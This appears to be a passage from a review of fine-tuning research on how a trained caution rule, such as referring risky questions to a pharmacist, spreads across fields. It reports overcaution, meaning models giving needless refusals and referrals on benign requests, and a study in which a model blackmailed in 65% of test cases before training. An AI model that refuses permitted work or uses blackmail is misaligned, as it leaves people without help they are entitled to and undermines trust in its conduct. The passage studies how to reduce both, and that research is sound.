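Drawing training pairs from several fields is the best-supported way to make a trained rule spread. Del Pinal and colleagues kept the number of safety examples at 500 and varied only how many categories they covered. Training on a single category cut harmful answers by at least 56 percentage points, from a starting rate above 90%, but training on many categories worked better still. Shahriar and colleagues found similar evidence for a variant of DPO in their study of three levels of advice, where one model learned to be cautious in two fields and forthcoming in a third. A developer with a budget of 3,000 pairs should therefore consider using 1,000 each from medicine, law and finance before using 3,000 from medicine. If the target field is known in advance, even synthetic pairs from that field may help more.

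Varying the prompts seems to matter, not only varying the subject. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to conversations used in reinforcement learning. Misconduct in the three tests fell faster, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

Including reasons in the chosen response had a larger effect than anything else covered here, but that effect was measured in SFT and on ethical dilemmas. Adding them takes little extra work, because a good referral needs a reason anyway. In overuse pairs, though, reasons could do harm, because an explanation of why the word "anticoagulant" doesn't call for a pharmacist would be the kind of padding those pairs are meant to remove.

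The case for overuse pairs rests more on logic than on experiments. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured a rise in refusals, which shows that caution can spread. ToolRLA's drop in needless refusals doesn't show that overuse pairs prevent this, because Liu raised beta at the same time. No study here tests whether overuse pairs from medicine prevent needless referrals in law. Until one does, each field in the data should have its own overuse pairs.

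Evidence suggests that leaving a rule's text in the prompt during training, to tell the model which of several rules is meant, often makes the model less likely to follow the rule when the text is absent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that line, though still often in capitals. They argue that because the line already made Spanish likely, training put little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. A hospital that trains a model with "Refer risky questions to a pharmacist" in every prompt could likewise get one that refers those questions only when told to.

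In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models to study how the training prompt affects the spread of learned behaviour, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear under other prompts too, while behaviour learned under an unusual role often stayed with that role. The more a prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its default state, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The study did not test whether behaviour spreads from one field to another.

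Both studies relied mainly on SFT for these results, and DPO may respond differently. In SFT, if the prompt already makes the right answer likely, training has little to correct. In DPO, every pair starts with a margin of zero and the same weight, however likely the prompt makes the chosen response. Still, it is safer to use the rule's text to generate the chosen response and then delete that text before training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their instructions. The exception is a product that will always run with the text. If the same model serves both patients and pharmacists, it is even an advantage for a referral rule to stay tied to the patients' system prompt.

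Another option is to train the model on the written policy itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs made no consistent difference on realistic tests, compared with documents about badly behaved ones. The results don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI's documents were mostly fictional scenarios not based on a constitution, and its later training included no safety data. Still, the mixed results make training on documents a poor first choice for a small team with a three-sentence policy.

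A developer can test the other remedies by leaving one field out of training and testing on it. The hospital could train one model on medical pairs alone and another on the same number of pairs split between medicine and finance, then ask both about leases. Comparing the second model with a third, trained on the split set with the reasons removed from the chosen responses, would show whether the reasons helped. If all three models refer to an expert both the tenant who has to leave by Friday and the one who only asks what "tenant" means, they have learned general caution, and the next pairs to write are overuse pairs.
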